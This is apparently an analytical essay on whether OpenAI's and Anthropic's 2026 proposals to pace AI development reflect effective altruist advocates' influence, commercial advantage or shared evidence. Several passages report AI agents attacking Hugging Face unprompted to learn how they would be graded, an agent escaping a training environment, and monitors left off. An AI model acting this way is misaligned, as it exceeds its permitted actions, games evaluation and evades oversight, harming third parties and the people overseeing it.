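# Do frontier AI companies' safety strategies follow earlier advocates' plans? The claim and how to test it

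## The claim, the companies and the advocates

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called for limits on their own technology. Between them, they proposed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, to require proof of safeguards before a model may pass a set level of capability, and to slow development. AI-risk advocates had been proposing similar measures for years. These advocates are people and organisations outside the companies who argue publicly for measures against catastrophic harm from advanced AI.

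In autumn 2026 several writers argued that advocates, particularly effective altruists, were behind the change. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources.) In the student paper the Stanford Review, Wang's *INVESTIGATION* (2026) described a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Émile Torres, a philosopher and long-standing critic of the movement, had already called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote of a "media manipulation playbook" in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, now urges slower development (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*).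 In the New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) argued the reverse, that Silicon Valley's elite took up the movement because it justified the wealth and power they already wanted.

These accusations differ: Wang alleges an organised campaign, Torres makes a point about what sort of organisation Anthropic is, and Goertzel criticises the press coverage of one resignation, which has little to do with company strategy. Goertzel uses "playbook" to mean a set of publicity tactics, whereas Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used it in 2023 to mean a published set of recommended measures, each useful on its own. Karnofsky's meaning is the relevant one for comparing plans.

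### Resemblance, influence and coordination

The claim that companies follow the advocates' plan can mean that the two plans have similar content (resemblance), that one helped cause the other (influence), or that the people behind them acted together by agreement (coordination).

Suppose a residents' group publishes a leaflet asking for a lower speed limit outside a school, and a year later the town council introduces one. If a car hit a child that spring and the council's engineers chose the standard remedy without having heard of the leaflet, the two plans resemble each other but the residents had no influence. If instead a councillor read the leaflet, liked it and put the idea to a vote, the residents influenced the council, even though nobody from the group ever spoke to anybody on it. Coordination would require something more, such as a meeting at which the group agreed to publish and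 the councillor agreed to follow up.

Anyone can check the resemblance by reading the leaflet and the by-law side by side. Influence is harder to establish because it depends on what the council would have done without the leaflet, and coordination needs evidence of an agreement. Some of these accusations are also more serious than others, since persuading a council is ordinary politics but a secret arrangement with a councillor might be a scandal.

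### The companies

OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Its chief executive is Sam Altman and its president is Greg Brockman. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei runs the company, which makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and Meta also has a large research staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety policy, a set of rules requiring stronger safeguards for models with specified dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023.

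The distinction between company and advocate is less clear at Anthropic than these labels suggest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls working on AI's risks in 2016, long before the company existed, and presents Anthropic as an attempt to make the whole industry safer by example. If he was already worried about these risks before founding the company, he need not have adopted that concern from a campaign group afterwards.

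### The advocates

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is the oldest organisation discussed here. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, before there was a frontier AI industry, and for most of its history its staff did mathematical research on how to make a very capable AI safe. MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to progress towards superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people.

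The Future of Life Institute is best known for its open letter of March 2023, in which it asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the laboratories did not pause.

Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, gives away money that comes mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. For about a decade it has funded a good deal of the research and policy work on AI risk. Any influence it has comes mainly through the people and organisations whose work its grants make possible.

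METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and it campaigns less than the others. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks that a model can complete on its own, based on how long they take a human. Companies use its results, and Amodei has named it as the kind of organization that could supply embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee.

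Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project. The group published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, and later *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes how governments might agree on a slowdown.

Effective altruism (EA) connects some of these groups. The movement took shape around 2010, and its early members mostly looked for the charities in poor countries that saved the most lives per dollar. Some of them then applied the same approach to human extinction. They reasoned that extinction would also prevent all later generations, so even a small reduction in its probability might be worth more than any ordinary charity, and they saw advanced AI as one of the likelier causes. People began building careers around these risks, with funding from donors including Moskovitz and, until 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency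 founder later convicted of fraud. The movement has no membership list, so "effective altruist" is a loose label that a critic can apply to a full-time employee of an EA charity or to somebody with an account on the movement's web forum. The label also doesn't cover all AI-risk advocates; MIRI, for example, is older than the movement.

### The events of 2026

On June 4, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor with no human help (date from Goldstein 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in the report that AI had not reached this point and might never do so, but that the company had already made substantial progress toward it. They reported that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic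 merged into its codebase. METR's measurements were consistent with this progress, with the length of task that models could reliably finish doubling roughly every four months.

Favaro and Clark worried that errors could compound. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, and if such models build the next generation, these flaws could become more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. They wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. They expected Anthropic to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did too, and thought a pause by one company alone would achieve much less.

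In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models, running many copies as agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Between July 8 and July 13 about 1,200 of these agents exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. MINT Research's *Inside the 1,200-agent operation that attacked Hugging Face* summarises an investigation that METR published on August 26. The investigation concluded that the agents were mainly seeking information on how OpenAI would grade them. OpenAI had monitors that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but was not running them on this test. In its own account, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

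The incident did little damage, but it matters a lot to the argument over influence because it gave companies and advocates the same new reason to want restraint. It cannot explain everything, because Anthropic's June report had already been public for almost seven weeks when, according to Wang, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 21.

On July 28, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Willison later recorded 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Two outside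 nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave organisational support, and Wang's case for coordination rests partly on their involvement.

Wang mistakenly describes the letter as a call to slow down. The signatories wanted the means to slow development later if necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported. Support varied by company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), reproduces a rough count from the day of publication that uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory.

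Executives soon went further than the letter. The day after it appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By early September, Pachocki was warning that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports this warning and OpenAI's pause of parts of its frontier development because of the Hugging Face attack.

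On Saturday, September 12, Amodei called for an actual slowdown (date from Cheng (2026), *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei defined pacing as limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, and stated that training and technical progress would continue. Amodei cited faster self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident as reasons, committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and asked for coordination, first among companies in democracies and then worldwide.

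Both companies published again on November 30. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covered Amodei's second essay, which outlined legislation that includes speed limits on self-improvement. Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. OpenAI's statement followed within hours (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

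In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen over time, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement did not specify where the first limit should lie or who would check compliance. In a commentary, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) read the statement as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI did say it had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment.

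### Disagreement among the advocates

If the companies were carrying out the advocates' plan, one might expect the advocates to be pleased, and some were slightly pleased. Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance that the world would choose a cautious course, largely because of the July letter. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the same letter was "softpedaling", and objected that it presented AI as a good thing that needed some extra care, when AI might destroy civilisation.

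The November essay also divided opinion, mostly over how far short it fell. In it, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Olle Häggström was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and arguing that the only sensible thing is to stop the car, while Amodei proposes to ease off the accelerator.

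Others would accept careful development, at least for now. Until the Hugging Face attack, Mowshowitz opposed forcing companies to slow down because he thought it was premature and the available tools were poor. He instead favoured better testing, more transparency and preparation in case a slowdown became necessary.

An advocate's published proposal may also not show what the advocate really wants. Leahy and Gabe, who think anyone who wants a halt should say so openly, complain that too many people they have talked to, including members of the AI safety community, think it would be best if progress stopped, but judge that infeasible and argue in public for something milder. If that is common, a company could adopt an advocate's published recommendation word for word and still do far less than the advocate thinks necessary.

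## The case that advocates shaped the companies

Two groups of writers, one hostile and one sympathetic, argue that advocates shaped the companies. The hostile writers think a network of effective altruists has manoeuvred the industry towards a slowdown. The sympathetic writers think the people running the companies were worried about AI long before they ran them, and formed their views in the same circles as the advocates. The two groups use much of the same evidence, and Page Hedley is important to both arguments.

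### The hostile version

The accusation predates 2026. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) summarised his theory as a $1 billion plot by billionaires from the effective altruism movement. By September 2026 the administration was attacking the movement by name. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

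That month the campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online published a version of the argument that explains more about how the influence would work. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects that people who invest in the AI laboratories also support the institutions that assess them, and that those who define the danger may end up officially judging it. This is a reasonable worry about conflicts of interest. Some of the supporting material is much weaker, such as the complaint that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, which has no bearing on who influenced Anthropic.

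Wang's October investigation for the Stanford Review is the most useful of the hostile accounts because it names people, sums and dates. Wang alleges that effective altruists used the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation to gain outsized influence over the debate on AI safety. Most of Wang's evidence concerns Guidelight and Encode AI, the two nonprofits that supported the letter.

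Guidelight's leaders are Page Hedley and Steven Adler. By Wang's account, Hedley has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at the EA Global conference in San Francisco in 2016, and was a director at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. He also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. If Wang is right, Hedley has belonged to the EA movement for a decade. Wang adds that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but the fund collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley joined Longview, so this is weak evidence about him.

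The case against Adler is weaker. Wang reports that Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute and calls its founder, Jason Crawford, a fellow effective altruist. Crawford is better known for promoting faster technological progress, so his institute would be an unlikely place to train people who want to slow AI down. Wang also found that Adler donated in April to a political action committee called Jobs and Democracy. Most of the committee's money comes from Public First, which gets most of its money from Anthropic, so Adler and Anthropic seem to share some political goals. But Adler gave money to the committee, and none of Anthropic's money reached him through these donations.

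Wang points to Encode AI's donors, who include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee and early investor in Anthropic, makes many of his grants through that fund. So an Anthropic investor helped fund a nonprofit that supported a letter by Anthropic employees. I would put more weight on this than on anybody's forum account, though it falls well short of showing that Tallinn was involved in the letter.

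Wang also traces donations to members of Congress. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign committee for 2025–26 and first among contributors to Obernolte's. If those donations bought any influence, it was a company's influence over politicians, whereas the claim at issue is that advocates influenced the company.

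The investigation makes a decent case that committed effective altruists helped organise the letter. It may even be right that the effort was premeditated. The letter appeared only a week after the disclosure, with so many signatures from rival companies that the organisers had quite possibly started earlier. But organisers normally plan petitions, and the nonprofits' support was public.

Wang has much less evidence about the executives. Someone who signs a letter agrees with it, but may have agreed before being asked to sign. Jack Clark, whom Willison lists among the signatories, had already used Anthropic's June report to ask for the option of a pause. Hedley and Adler could have given Clark and Amodei an occasion to repeat their views without changing them.

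### What the executives thought before they had companies

The sympathetic version starts from those earlier views. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) answers a different accusation, that companies exaggerate the danger to raise their share price or win favourable regulation. One of his replies is that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell, with Amodei as his main example.

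On October 27, 2013, about two years before OpenAI was founded, five people met to argue about whether MIRI was taking the right approach. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called the meeting. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, spoke for the institute. The other two were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Amodei, who was doing postdoctoral research in biophysics at Stanford. MIRI (2014) published a summary and a 62-page transcript, and introduced Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei as members of the effective altruism community.

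As Alexander says, Amodei was discussing the dangers of very capable AI by then, but he spent much of the meeting disagreeing with Yudkowsky. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky opened by saying that he often talked with Amodei and Steinhardt about how bad MIRI's strategy was. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that pursues smiling faces instead of human happiness, and so fills the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt found this kind of failure implausible. They also thought people could fairly easily examine the internal state of an AI that only answered questions, while Yudkowsky expected much of it to be opaque at first.

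The discussion came closest to the proposals of 2026 on the question of whether others would take the problem seriously. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to rally people behind safety. Amodei mentioned that NASA took asteroids seriously, and that he believed DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Karnofsky recalled cases where people had recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed not to do certain things with it until everyone was ready, often with the government taking control. Yudkowsky thought rallying people would be hard, and doubted that anybody could explain the problem to politicians.

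Karnofsky also argued that the hardest safety problems should wait for better AI tools, which could help to solve them. Frontier developers now plan to use AI to speed up safety research, a plan that Lifland calls nebulous. This is a good candidate for an idea that reached the companies from that meeting, if any did, although MIRI opposed it. A company could be heavily influenced by people in this community and still reject the advice of the community's best-known organisation.

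By July 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice, he said that he and his colleagues also thought a little about how to get AI organisations to cooperate with each other and with policymakers (Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). Wiblin asked how developers could avoid an arms race in which they neglected safety. Amodei replied that it helped that people at OpenAI and DeepMind were friends. He wondered how this would work with many more organisations and hoped the newcomers would cooperate too. The phrase "arms race" was Wiblin's in this exchange, although Alexander presents the arms race as a fear that Amodei brought up.

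Other parts of the interview fit the story less well. Amodei disagreed with people at places like MIRI who thought AI would destroy humanity by default, though he thought the possibility serious enough to guard against. He said he was not trying to slow AI progress and might even be speeding it up a little. When Wiblin asked whether it would be better for AI to arrive later, Amodei granted that safety considerations alone always favour more time, but he doubted that a delay would help much if the hardest problems became solvable only in the last couple of years before it arrived.

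The blogger jefftk's notes from the same month, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), give a similar impression. Amodei told him that the most valuable safety research was also useful for present-day problems, and that researchers could pursue it like any other machine learning.

This is good evidence that Amodei wanted AI developers to cooperate long before he ran one, but not that he always wanted them to slow down, because in 2017 he said he was not trying to do that. He changed his mind over the next nine years, possibly because of advocates and possibly because of the progress of his own company's models. We can't tell which from what he said in 2013 or 2017.

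### Hedley's presentation

In 2017 Amodei also hired Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer who now helps to lead Guidelight, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. The New Yorker reported in April 2026, in a passage that Alexander quotes, that Hedley gave OpenAI's executives an early presentation on how to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. He suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of AI laboratories, which would eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO.

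As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman did not see how the idea would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

This episode is better evidence of influence than a long list of affiliations. Hedley, who was active in effective altruism, put a specific proposal to identifiable executives, and in November 2026 Brockman signed a statement asking developers to agree on limits. But the proposal failed when Hedley made it, about nine years before Brockman signed anything similar. The account of Brockman's reaction also rests on Hedley's memory of an argument he lost.

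Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been exposed to similar ideas even earlier. In a blog post in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, three of the five who had met in 2013.

### Shared money and staff

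Advocates and their donors also helped these companies get started. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel, who was then MIRI's lead donor and became DeepMind's first investor. Campos and Schiff recount this in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* and also credit MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with most of the early influential writing on AI risk. Researchers and policymakers still use terms the two institutes promoted, such as "alignment", meaning that an AI's goals match what people want.

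OpenAI began as a nonprofit and needed donors. In Wiblin's interview, Amodei named the main donors as Elon Musk, Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, who gave through his foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy said openly that it wanted a say in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, another OpenAI researcher, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

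When the Amodeis and others left to found Anthropic, some of the same donors invested. Moskovitz and Tallinn both put money in early, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes them as among the AI safety movement's most influential donors. Tallinn had been interested in AI safety since at least 2011, when he said in an exchange with Karnofsky that he hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly (GiveWell, 2011). Bankman-Fried's company FTX later bought about $500 million of Anthropic's shares.

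The importance of these investments is easily overstated. FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, and its administrators sold them after the exchange went bankrupt. Anthropic's founders had worked on some of the best AI models and could probably have raised the money from ordinary venture capitalists. Investors known for caring about safety may have helped more with recruitment, by reassuring researchers who had doubts about joining another AI company.

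The people who moved between the advocates and the companies probably mattered more than the money. Christiano was doing mathematical work that came out of a MIRI workshop in 2012. At OpenAI in 2017, he and Amodei were the whole safety team. With colleagues there and at DeepMind, they published a way of training AI on people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with a method developed from this one. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Its evaluation team became METR, which Amodei names as a possible source of embedded evaluators.

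Karnofsky moved in the other direction. He published his playbook in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025, where his work has included its Responsible Scaling Policy. He is married to Daniela Amodei, who is now the company's president. He has little need to campaign for Anthropic to consider his ideas.

Less senior staff have also come from these circles. Goertzel argues that Coxon was worried about AI destroying humanity before he took jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he belonged to an organised ideological group. Goertzel is criticising how Coxon presented his resignation, but if he is right, the case also suggests how a movement could affect a company without lobbying its executives, since enough employees with the same worries can make some decisions awkward for management.

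### From opportunity to effect

The main objection to this argument is that a tie to a company gives someone an opportunity to influence it, which people often don't use. The community of people who worried about very capable AI in 2013 was small, so almost anyone who later became important in the field will have shared a house, a donor or a conference stage with an advocate, whether or not the advocate changed any of their views.

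Some people with close ties to advocates did not do what advocates wanted. Thiel paid for much of MIRI's early work and has since become a fierce critic of people who want to slow technology down. Brockman heard Hedley's case for a coalition and asked about fundraising. OpenAI's history also suggests that advocates had limited control over the company. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Two of the four directors responsible, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had connections to effective altruism, but he returned within five days. As late as April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, political committees backed by OpenAI and Meta were dismissing the AI safety community as "doomers" who impeded American progress.

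The best reply to this objection is that people can be influenced through their early contacts as well as through direct advice. A politician who grew up in a church may now vote much as its bishops would like without ever having taken advice from one. A search of her diary would find nothing, but the church could still have influenced her a great deal by teaching her which questions matter and introducing her to the people whose judgement she trusts. Amodei was in a similar position. He was already arguing about AI safety with advocates before he had a company, and he later worked with several people from the same circles, so advocates could have influenced him without approaching him with a plan in 2026.

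This reply is strongest where the ties produced something we can examine, such as Christiano's training method and METR's evaluations. Companies use both, and we know who developed them. The reply is also much stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Axios reported that soon after the Hugging Face attack, Altman told a podcast that developers "may have to pace" AI, and that he called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He had known the advocates' arguments for over a decade by then, and the attack quite possibly persuaded him where they had not.

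Even for Anthropic, the comparison with the church explains a general concern better than a particular policy. It fits Amodei's long interest in cooperation, but he came out of the same circles in 2017 with no wish to slow AI down. It also makes it hard to say who influenced whom, because Amodei and Karnofsky belonged to the community that supposedly influenced their company. Close ties can also let the industry influence the movement. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) worries about what those ties have done to the movement.

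## Rival explanations: commercial advantage, shared evidence and influence in reverse

The ties between advocates and companies also fit explanations in which the advocates did not influence the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI might want regulation because it would hurt their competitors, or they might have drawn similar conclusions to the advocates from the same evidence. The companies might even have influenced the advocates, who then changed their proposals to resemble the companies' own.

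### Commercial advantage

In October 2025, David Sacks replied to a post by Jack Clark by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that firms shape regulation to serve their own interests, for example by burdening smaller rivals. A month later, Sacks blamed effective altruist donors for the public's distrust of AI.

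The two accusations are hard to combine, because a company that wants to keep competitors out needs rules that small firms can't afford to follow, whereas a donor who wants AI to slow down needs rules that bind the biggest firms. Sacks could be right about both, but then Anthropic and the donors should be asking for different laws.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, explains how the capture would work. Anthropic would use fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, and the rules would remove startups and open-source models as competitors. After Amodei's November essay, Sacks gave the economic reasoning in a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He wrote that Amodei's requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that they don't work for the many small custom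 models that businesses use. In August, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of that revenue on it, while a startup with sales of $20 million would spend all of its revenue.

Industries have captured regulators before. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the airlines, which gained control of the Civil Aeronautics Board. The board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years.

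Amodei replied to Sacks and other critics in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only the most advanced models. Lawfare found that he repeatedly made the same request in a January essay. These exemptions mostly answer the worry about the startup with $20 million in sales. They do less for a company just above the threshold, which would have the same obligations as Anthropic and a fraction of the money. They also may not last, because safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones anybody can download and modify, as VandeHei and Allen point out.

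Kahn answers that a rule can favour large firms and still be worth having. Restaurant chains probably cope with food safety rules more easily than family restaurants do, but San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the rules. He is right, but a rule's benefit to the public doesn't tell us why a company proposed it.

Dave Karpf's criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is harder to answer because he accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. He objects that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace it wants to set, that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public, and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. One benefit is that the government would make rivals adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

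Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf asks who would pay an evaluator at Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills on a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job at the company, while one on equal pay will get it from funders who are themselves heavily invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

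An exemption for small firms would not address this problem, but a law that gave evaluators their own powers and independent pay might solve much of it. Karpf is less convincing when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already asked in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and in November he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Still, a company risks little by asking for a law that Congress seems unlikely to pass, so how it responds to actual bills is better evidence of what it wants.

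In a September report that ABC News carried as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press asked more directly what the companies had to gain. Both wanted fresh capital, and a reputation as cautious market leaders could help them sell shares. They also had political goals before the midterm elections, and by speaking first they could set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, added that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

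The timing gives some support to the stock market explanation. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* noted that Anthropic's June request for the option of a pause came days after it had filed confidentially to go public. But if the listing had been the main motive, the warnings should have faded afterward, and Amodei proposed legislation on November 30, when the shares were already trading. Investors don't seem to have minded. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

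Sacks proposed his own test in September, when he told the companies to slow down without an approval process or an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He implied that if they were sincere, they would not need anything in return. Anthropic has since slowed down a little by itself, but its promised 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. A company might ask the law to require more than it does voluntarily because it wants to burden its rivals, or because it fears falling behind less careful ones, so we can't tell from this difference which motive Anthropic has.

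### Alexander's three replies

Alexander gives three reasons for thinking the commercial explanation is clearly false. Experts with no ties to a big AI company are just as worried as the companies' leaders, the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first, Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning and began campaigning about the danger in 2023. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton was at Google until he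 quit to speak freely. Others, including Daniel Kokotajlo, gave up or risked losing a great deal of stock when they left AI companies. People who resign over a danger are more worried than those who stay, so the survey is better evidence.

This argument and the one about earlier warnings, which the records of 2013 and 2017 partly support, are both about Amodei's sincerity. They make it hard to believe that he invented the danger to sell shares, but they provide almost no evidence about why he prefers particular rules. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe might want embedded evaluators, a complete halt, or the product liability that Sacks recommends. Neither argument answers Karpf's criticism, because Karpf already grants that Amodei is sincere.

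Alexander's third argument does bear on policy. A company trying to capture its regulator should ask for rules that politicians might pass, and avoid giving the government powers that could be used against it. Events in Washington suggest that if Anthropic was trying to do this, it did it badly. Its June proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration there, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days after Amodei published them, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The order was temporary, and the proposals may not have caused it, but it showed how much damage a government with such powers can do to a company. By October, officials had come to see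 AI leaders as a "monumental political liability", according to Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026).

So the warnings were a poor way to win favourable regulation in 2026, though companies sometimes pursue foolish plans. The warnings may have been a better way to win recruits, customers and investors, so the argument weakens Sacks's version much more than the Associated Press's.

The commercial explanation also doesn't need a plot, because a sincere person could come to favour policies that suit his company without noticing. Amodei believes Anthropic makes AI safer through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its good practices because these attract staff and customers. In November he wrote that this works better if Anthropic is the leading company. He also said that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission. But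 anyone who believes the theory has a safety reason to want Anthropic in front. He had written in September that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and if every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in the lead.

Motives are a poor guide to whether a claim is true. Tyler Johnston argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that industry insiders are promoting the story that AI safety is a "psyop", and that they have their own reasons to want AI unregulated. Sacks himself is a venture capitalist. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) that a risk can't be dismissed just because some wealthy people think it is serious.

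### Shared evidence

Amodei says his policies changed because the technology changed. He set out most of the history on June 10, 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon, or might itself behave dangerously, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written too early might impose pointless work while missing the real risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. If a company commits to a fixed list of safety requirements, he says, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list at all. He says this is why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks.

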